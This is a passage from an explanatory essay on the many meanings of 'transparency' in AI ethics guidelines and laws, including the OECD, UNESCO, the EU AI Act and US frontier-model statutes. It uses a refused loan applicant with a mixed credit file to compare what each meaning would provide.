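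Guidelines also differ on how to achieve transparency. Data protection authorities and non-profit organisations are the main supporters of audits, in which someone inspects the system. Companies propose most of the technical solutions, which is unsurprising because they can build these themselves but must give auditors access to their systems. One document suggests ensuring that AI meets the public's expectations instead of requiring that people be able to understand it.

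### Why one heading exaggerates agreement

Suppose that of ten guidelines, four require lenders to tell applicants that a program scored them, three require lenders to publish the program, and three require lenders to give reasons for each refusal. A researcher who codes all three requirements as transparency will find that all ten guidelines call for it, even though no single requirement appears in more than four.

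Counting each word separately would have the opposite problem, because guidelines can use different words for the same requirement. One may call for "explainability" and another for "understandability" when both mean that applicants should get reasons, so some grouping is necessary. Grouping the passages by what someone must show and to whom, regardless of the word used, would be more informative.

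Jobin and colleagues report that the documents converge on principles but differ on what those principles mean, with "significant variation" in how they interpret transparency. The "73 of 84" figure is evidence that organisations agree the subject belongs in an ethics guideline, not that they agree on what a transparent system is.

A larger survey, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), has the same limitation. It sorted the contents of 200 guidelines into 17 principles. The most common principle, found in 165 documents (82.5%), was again about transparency, but its heading was "transparency/explainability/auditability", and it covered the transparency of organisations as well as of algorithms. A guideline that called only for audits could count towards that total, although Jobin and colleagues treat audits as a means of achieving transparency.

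The two percentages come from different samples and different headings, so the difference between 87% and 82.5% doesn't show that support fell. Including more documents makes a survey more representative but doesn't narrow a broad category.

### The same words in three guidelines

Individual guidelines also relate these terms to one another differently. The 2019 guidelines of the EU's High-Level Expert Group divide the transparency requirement into traceability, explainability and communication. In PANELFIT's summary, explainability extends to the human decisions around a system, such as where to apply it. A lender would have to explain why it uses a network for loans, as well as how the network works. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what its capabilities and limitations are.

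The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a principle called "transparency and explainability" in its 2019 *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. In May 2024, its members revised the text to say that people should get information about the sources of the data as well as the factors and logic behind an output, but only "where feasible and useful". People harmed by an output should still get information that enables them to challenge it.

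This revision is partly an improvement for the refused applicant. Knowing that the data came from the credit agency would tell the applicant where to complain. But the revision also adds a feasibility qualification that the 2019 wording didn't have, so a lender with a neural network could answer that listing the factors isn't feasible. The best reply is probably that the lender can always name the source of the file, even if it can't explain the network.

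The revision also moved traceability from the principle on robustness and safety to the one on accountability. Neither version placed traceability under transparency.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, uses the same double name in its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The Recommendation calls for more protections for individuals than the other two do. Under it, people should know when a decision relies on AI, and should be able to see the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms and put their case to an employee who can review and correct the decision. In the loan case, that employee could compare the dates of birth and remove the stranger's debts.

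UNESCO describes transparency and explainability as closely related, and the difference between them is not very clear. Transparency may include insight into the factors behind a particular decision, while explainability means making results intelligible. An explanation such as "Missed payments −80" seems to provide both. UNESCO treats traceability as part of explainability, saying that the steps leading to a result should be "understandable and traceable".

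| Guideline | Name of the principle | Place of traceability | Place of explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethically Aligned Design, First Edition | Transparency | Among the concepts it "also addresses" | Among the concepts it "also addresses" |
| EU Expert Group | Transparency | One of three parts | One of three parts |
| OECD, revised 2024 | Transparency and explainability | Under accountability | In the name |
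| UNESCO | Transparency and explainability | In the description of explainability | In the name |

The last three do not treat interpretability separately. How a guideline groups these concepts can affect what a promise to follow its transparency principle requires. For example, if a lender promised to follow only that principle and then deleted its records after a week, it would break the Expert Group's transparency requirement. It would not break the OECD's principle of transparency and explainability, provided it had already given the applicant the required information, but it would breach the OECD's separate accountability principle.

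### Four provisions of the EU AI Act

The AI Act uses "transparency" in several ways, most broadly in Recital 27. A recital is an introductory paragraph that explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but imposes no duties. *Recital 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) refers to the Expert Group's seven principles, which it describes as non-binding. Its description of transparency includes appropriate traceability and explainability, telling people that they are interacting with AI, informing deployers of a system's capabilities and limitations, and informing affected people of their rights.

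The binding articles divide these matters among different people:

| Provision | Who gets information | What they learn | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Deployers | How to interpret and use a high-risk system's output | 2 December 2027 for lending |
| Article 50 | People who meet AI or its products | That they face an AI system or AI-made content | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | People affected by a decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally 2 August 2026 |

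#### Instructions for the lender

According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk AI system must be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as a lender that buys a scoring network. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, human oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs.

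This article gives the applicant no right to see the instructions. For the lender, "interpret" could be a modest requirement. If the provider explains that a score below 550 indicates a high risk of default, a loan officer could use the score correctly without knowing what lowered it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72* is more demanding, because it says deployers should be able to understand how the system works. But the article requires information about a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider could argue that it has nothing to describe if its network lacks that ability.

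The instructions must specify the input data when appropriate, and this requirement could help with the mixed file. A careful provider might therefore warn lenders to use only credit files that the agency has matched by date of birth as well as name. The warning would have prevented the refusal, but only if the lender had followed it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the logging duties, also postponed Article 13 to the same dates. No European standard has settled how much transparency is "sufficient". According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the only harmonised standard published for high-risk systems was about quality management. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law.

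#### A notice that it is AI

Article 50 of the EU AI Act is meant to help people recognise AI. According to the European Commission, providers must design systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with AI, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Deployers must tell people about deepfakes, emotion recognition, and certain unreviewed AI-generated texts on matters of public interest.

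These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, with one exception. In the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council gave providers whose systems were already on the market before August until 2 December to comply with the duty to mark content. That extra time has now run out. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the duty as postponed to 2 December, but the postponement applied only to those providers.

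If the applicant used the lender's chatbot, Article 50 would require a notice that it was a chatbot, but not an explanation of the refusal. If the applicant instead filled in an ordinary web form that a program scored in the background, there would probably be no direct interaction to disclose.

#### An explanation for the applicant

The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out the provision that would help the applicant most, though the provision doesn't contain the word "transparency". It gives a person the right to demand that the deployer provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision relied on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure, and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful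 to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

How much detail "main elements" requires is not settled. "Your credit score was too low" is arguably the main element of the refusal, but it would not reveal the mix-up. BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the lender should disclose the specific data it used and how these led to the result. It also wants lenders to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain.

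BEUC is a lobby group, and this is its proposal for official guidelines, not a court's interpretation. But its main argument, that an explanation has to be good enough for people to use their other rights, is sound. It quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski: "If one has a right to correction, one needs to see errors." For the mixed file, this means disclosing the entry "missed payments" and who supplied it, because otherwise the applicant can't ask anyone to correct it.

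Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. In the Austrian credit case, the Court of Justice recognised a right to an explanation of automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation. Article 86 may therefore matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a score, since it isn't limited to decisions a machine makes alone.

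artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the article's start date, which the amending regulation didn't postpone. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify lending systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. An applicant who relied on Article 86 today would probably be told that no lending system yet counts as high-risk. The exemption for older systems that haven't changed significantly also seems to apply to this right, because the European Parliament and Council worded it to cover the whole AI Act. Until these points are settled, data protection law is the safer basis for a request.

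### Transparency about the developer

In two American state laws, transparency is mainly about companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53, the "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act", has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

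These large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone cause more than 50 deaths. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report with the model's intended uses and a summary of their risk assessments. They may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

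Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The public doesn't see the individual reports, so this is transparency towards the government. From 2027 the office is to publish anonymised summaries.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

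Neither law would normally cover the lender, because its network is far too small. If the lender rented a language model from a large developer, the applicant could read that developer's framework and learn, for example, how it guards against biological weapons. The framework would contain nothing about credit files, because the laws are meant to address a different danger. Similarly, a regulator could not learn from explanations of loan refusals whether a company has a plan for what to do if it loses control of its model.

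A developer can also meet these publication duties without understanding its model, because it has to describe its tests, thresholds and safeguards but not the reasons for individual outputs. SB 53 is therefore closer to ISO/IEC's definition of organisational transparency, which is about how an organisation communicates its activities and decisions, than to the test in *Ethically Aligned Design*.

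### Seven senses and one applicant

The guidelines and laws use "transparency", or put under it, at least the following:

| Sense | A text that uses it | Would it help the refused applicant? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for an individual decision | UNESCO's recommendation | Yes, it would reveal the missed payments |
| Information on the sources of the data | OECD principle, revised 2024 | Yes, it would identify the credit agency |
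| Records that allow tracing | EU Expert Group's guidelines | Yes, if an investigator can see them |
| Instructions for professional users | AI Act, Article 13 | Only indirectly, by helping the lender avoid mistakes |
| Notice that AI is involved | AI Act, Article 50 | Hardly |
| Publication of safety frameworks | California's SB 53 | No |
| Reports of incidents to the authorities | New York's RAISE Act | No |

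The applicant needs the reasons first, because without them there is no sign that anything is wrong with the file. The applicant can then use the source of the data to find out where to complain, and the records to prove that the debts belong to someone else. The source and the records become more important if the lender can't explain its network's decision. An applicant who has the agency's name and a copy of the credit file can find the stranger's debts even if nobody knows how much they affected the decision.

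## Why the word stays loose, and whether that is a fault

There are several possible explanations for why guidelines and laws use "transparency" in so many senses. Good evidence supports some of them, while others are guesses about what the drafters had in mind.

### Five possible causes

*Ethically Aligned Design* had many authors, who did not necessarily agree with all of it. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that drafters with very different interests can agree only on abstract principles. This is plausible, since a bank, a consumer group and an engineer might all sign "lending should be transparent" but not "lenders must publish their point values". Still, it would take meeting minutes or early drafts to show that IEEE's volunteers chose vague words to settle a dispute. Committees can also write precise definitions when they have to, as one did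 for IEEE 7001, which needed requirements that an assessor could check.

The best-supported explanation is that different disciplines give the word different meanings. Computer scientists and ethicists, for instance, use "transparent" in almost opposite senses. Researchers disagree even within one field. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) notes that some treat explainability and interpretability as synonyms while others distinguish them sharply.

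Meanings also change when one field borrows a term from another. *Towards Transparent Ethical AI* (Farooq, 2025), a paper about robots, credits Lipton with defining transparency as model interpretability plus post hoc explanations. Lipton instead treats transparency as one kind of interpretability, so anyone who relies on Farooq will attribute the wrong definition to Lipton.

People also need different information. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. Users rated sources and citations higher than the other groups did, while policymakers rated independent audits and information about training data higher. All three groups largely agreed on what transparency is for, above all accuracy and privacy. They differed more on how well current practices reflected their needs. Only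 28% of users said "very well", compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

This gives drafters a reason to choose a broad word, but the survey doesn't show that any drafter reasoned this way. It is also limited evidence about lending, because it covered generative AI tools and the researchers found many of the policymakers through personal contacts.

The idea that translation made the terms loose is mostly conjecture. French has a single word for explicability and explainability, which may have blurred the two in some European texts, but this can hardly explain why IEEE, writing in English, left its terms undefined.

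Finally, some organisations benefit from a promise nobody can check. Mittelstadt points out that developers give up nothing by signing a code without clear, enforceable obligations, and can improve their reputation immediately. Havrda and Rakova (2020) add in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation* that competition and intellectual property protection may discourage companies from opening their systems. Companies have also become more secretive. According to Smith and colleagues, developers' average score on a Stanford index of 100 transparency indicators fell by 17 points from 2024 to 2025.

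So companies have a motive for keeping "transparency" vague, but that doesn't prove they made it vague. UNESCO has no AI products to sell, and its account of transparency and explainability is not very clear either.

### The case against a loose word

Critics of loose principles argue roughly as follows:

1. If nobody can say exactly what a duty requires, nobody can test whether an organisation meets it.
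2. If nobody can test this, any organisation can claim to meet it.
3. An organisation that can make the claim for free has less reason to improve, and regulators have less reason to step in.
4. So loose principles protect poor practice.

The lender could announce that it is "committed to transparent lending" without changing any of its refusal letters. It could even say so sincerely, if it thinks transparency means publishing its average error rate. *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for putting AI ethics into practice, notes that sets of principles use slightly different terms, so it is hard to be sure they mean the same thing. It adds that varying interpretations widen the gap between principles and practice.

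However, a vague duty can be tested if somebody other than the lender has the authority to interpret it. The phrase "meaningful information" is imprecise, but the Court of Justice could still rule on what it required in the Austrian credit case.

Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine supports this. The principles of medical ethics are abstract too, but doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a long professional history to learn good conduct from. Medicine also has tested methods for turning principles into practice, and courts and licensing boards that can punish negligence. Mittelstadt argues that AI development lacks all four. A negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, while IEEE's harshest penalty is expulsion, and an expelled member can go on building AI systems. The European Union has since adopted the AI Act, but its transparency duties for lending systems don't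 apply until December 2027.

The claim that guidelines leave practice unchanged has some empirical support. Mittelstadt cites a study which found that the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on the everyday decisions of software professionals and students. A meta-analysis of research on codes of conduct found that having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour unless the organisation made it part of its culture and enforced it.

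Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, asked about AI ethics directly in interviews with six people at five companies in Finland, ranging from a small healthcare software firm to a multinational vehicle manufacturer. All six said that taking ethics into account was useful, but that their development practices did not do so. None of the companies used a tool or method designed for the purpose.

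The developers did care about transparency under more practical names. Four of the five companies had taken steps to record who decided what during development. They were less interested in what users could see. A developer of software for paper mills thought the workers there didn't need to know what happens inside the system. Yet the developers expected users to judge the system's suggestions critically and take the main responsibility for the outcome. A loan officer in that position would have to catch the mistake in the mixed file without seeing any reasons for the score.

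Six interviews can't represent an industry, and the First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* had only just appeared. But later evidence also suggests that practitioners get little help from definitions. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight either hadn't tested whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were. Only three listed regulatory compliance as a goal. Even so, about three-quarters found the methods at least moderately helpful, so people can evidently get some use out of explanations without agreeing on how to define them.

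None of these studies isolates the effect of vague wording. Developers might ignore a precise guideline just as readily if nobody enforced it. In the Finnish study, the healthcare developer said that strict regulations already covered such matters, which suggests that enforcement is at least as important as wording. To separate the two, researchers would have to give some developers a vague principle and others a precise one, with no penalties for either group, and compare what they build.

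### The case for a loose word

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains how people who disagree about fundamental values can still make law together. He calls an agreement "incompletely theorized" if the people who accept it don't share a complete line of reasoning from a general theory to a concrete result. For instance, people can agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Similarly, legislators have been able to create large regulatory agencies by agreeing that regulation must be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving others to work out what those words mean.

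*Ethically Aligned Design* similarly recommended testable levels of transparency but left the IEEE 7001 working group to define them. If IEEE's volunteers had insisted on defining every level first, they might never have published the guideline.

But Sunstein's main argument is about the reverse case, where people agree on a particular outcome and a modest reason for it while disagreeing about the theory. Suppose the lender considers naming the missed payments in its refusal letters. A consumer group may support this because people deserve reasons, a regulator because it helps detect discrimination, and the lender because it expects fewer complaints. They can agree on the letter without agreeing on what transparency is. Sunstein's argument therefore supports specific duties at least as strongly as it supports broad principles.

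*Bridging the Gap* (2021) applies Sunstein's idea to AI policy and warns that if people agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", they may stop discussing their disagreements and still have no policy to carry out. The paper calls this a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario" and recommends tying agreements to concrete policies, such as a certification scheme with specified tests.

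A vague principle can still help someone who has to apply it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) accepts that AI principles are vague, but suggests that a company's internal auditors use them as a "North Star" when they assess a system before its release. The lender's auditors could ask what "transparent lending" would mean to a rejected applicant, and discover that the lender's letters give no reasons. But the auditors work for the lender, which can ignore them.

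Defenders of broad principles also expect each sector to supply the details, but this doesn't happen automatically. *Systematic Literature Review* (2025), which covers research on AI in education, lists 15 definitions of explainable AI in that field. The disagreement is smaller than 15 definitions would imply, because two of them are almost identical, both requiring that "human experts" be able to understand the results. But others refer to humans in general, and a school that had to explain a grade to a 12-year-old would need to know whether the definition meant experts or people in general.

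A loose word is therefore most defensible at the start of a process, when a standards body, court or regulator has the job of making it specific. In an advertisement or a contract, the organisation that makes the promise may also interpret it, so a loose word is least defensible there.

### Seeing without being able to act

Even a well-defined kind of transparency might be the wrong thing to ask for. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) examines the reasoning behind demands for transparency: observing a system produces insight, and insight produces the knowledge needed to govern it. This works only if the information is legible, the audience is able and willing to understand it, and somebody acts on it.

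In the loan case, the reasoning could fail at any of these points. The lender might send the full calculation to an applicant who can't follow it. Another applicant might have all the relevant information, understand it perfectly and spot the stranger's debts, but still not get the loan because the credit agency doesn't reply.

Visibility can also serve the people watching. Ananny and Crawford recall New York's 18th-century "Lantern Laws", which required enslaved people to carry lamps after dark unless a white person accompanied them. Being visible gave them no power over anyone. Lending is a far milder case, but there too the lender sees much more of the applicant's finances than the applicant sees of the lender's methods.

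Ananny and Crawford propose looking across a system, at the people, organisations and machines it connects, instead of inside it. This approach suits the mixed file well, because the mistake arose at the credit agency and nobody could have found it by studying the lender's network.

The survey by Smith and colleagues provides some evidence that publishing information isn't enough. Developers describe their systems' tests and limitations in documents called system cards. Only 29% of users knew of these cards or had used them, compared with 73% of builders, and the users who knew of them found them less useful than builders did.

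One reply is to make transparency work better. In *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems*, Bates, Kennedy and Medina Perea (2024) build on Ananny and Crawford's criticism and on their own difficulties in describing public-sector data systems. They propose accounts that are relevant and useful to diverse publics. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) draws on an older distinction between nominal and effective transparency. For example, a lender that published 900 pages nobody read would be only nominally transparent.

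But clearer accounts don't give anyone the power to correct a mistake. A better reply is that transparency is only a means, as Turilli and Floridi argued, and a means can be necessary without being sufficient. UNESCO's recommendation addresses this by combining access to reasons with access to an employee who can change the decision. Ananny and Crawford's objection is therefore much more damaging to a duty to publish documents than to a duty to give reasons combined with a right to correction.

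### Three remedies

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* suggests defining the terms "once and for all", after comparing how people use them and agreeing on criteria for a good definition. This approach is more promising for transparency than for fairness or dignity, because much of the confusion about transparency comes from people using one word for different things. Mittelstadt describes fairness and dignity as "essentially contested concepts", whose meaning depends on people's political and philosophical beliefs, so even a careful definition of fairness would probably not end the disagreement.

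It is difficult to get everyone to adopt the same definitions. ISO/IEC and NIST have each published their own, and the two sets don't match. Ehsan and Riedl (2022), in *Social Construction of XAI*, argue that a single definition of explainability is neither feasible nor desirable at this stage because different groups interpret the term differently. They fear that standardising it too early could stifle innovation. Smith and colleagues likewise reject a single standard for transparency.

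A single definition can allow different audiences to receive different information. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* begins its definition of an explainable system with the words "Given an audience", so the same definition applies whoever the audience is. ISO/IEC's specification on explainability does much the same.

Another remedy, then, is to name the recipient and the purpose each time. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, want to define the requirements for an explanation by its function, what its users already know and what information is available. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) organises the design of explanations around who, what and how.

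Moshkovitz and colleagues ask researchers to specify what they are explaining and to whom. Under their five-point checklist, a paper should define its aim precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, test whether its explanations are faithful, describe a real use, and evaluate the explanations with the intended users. Of 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, only 11% formally defined their aim. This figure is approximate because a language model did the counting, and its answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a sample of 25.

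The survey by Smith and colleagues suggests that the information people need depends on their situation as well as on who they are. In an everyday scenario, 12% of users chose information about a system's limits as one of the three most useful features, but 44% of the same users did so when considering a health question. Similarly, a loan applicant first wants to know what the lender considers and, if refused, wants to know why.

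The most radical remedy is to stop using the word "transparency". *Rigor in AI* (2025) asks researchers to avoid terms whose other meanings could mislead readers, and this word is an obvious candidate. Smith and colleagues propose the narrower step of using "disclosure" for laws that require a notice about AI, such as Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, so that nobody thinks the broader problem has been solved. About a third of the policymakers in their survey gave priority to such notices, but only 13–15% of users and builders did.

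The bank that wants a "transparent" system from its supplier could apply each remedy to its contract. The wording below is invented.

| Remedy | What the contract could say | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vocabulary | "The system shall be transparent as defined in ISO/IEC 22989." | The supplier can comply without being able to explain a refusal |
| Recipient and purpose | "For each refusal, the system shall identify the entries that lowered the score and their source, so that the applicant can dispute errors." | Investigators and regulators need clauses of their own |
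| No umbrella word | "The supplier shall disclose error rates, keep decision logs and explain refusals." | The list may omit something that nobody thought of |

For this bank, naming the recipient and purpose works best, because the supplier then knows what to build and an assessor knows what to check. The assessor could submit a file with known errors and see whether the system identifies the right entries. But a list of specific duties will always have gaps, which a general duty of transparency can help fill. If the bank later needs the supplier's record of how it matched names to debts, and no clause mentions that record, the bank could argue that the general duty covers it. A contract with a general duty should also name an independent person to decide what that duty covers.
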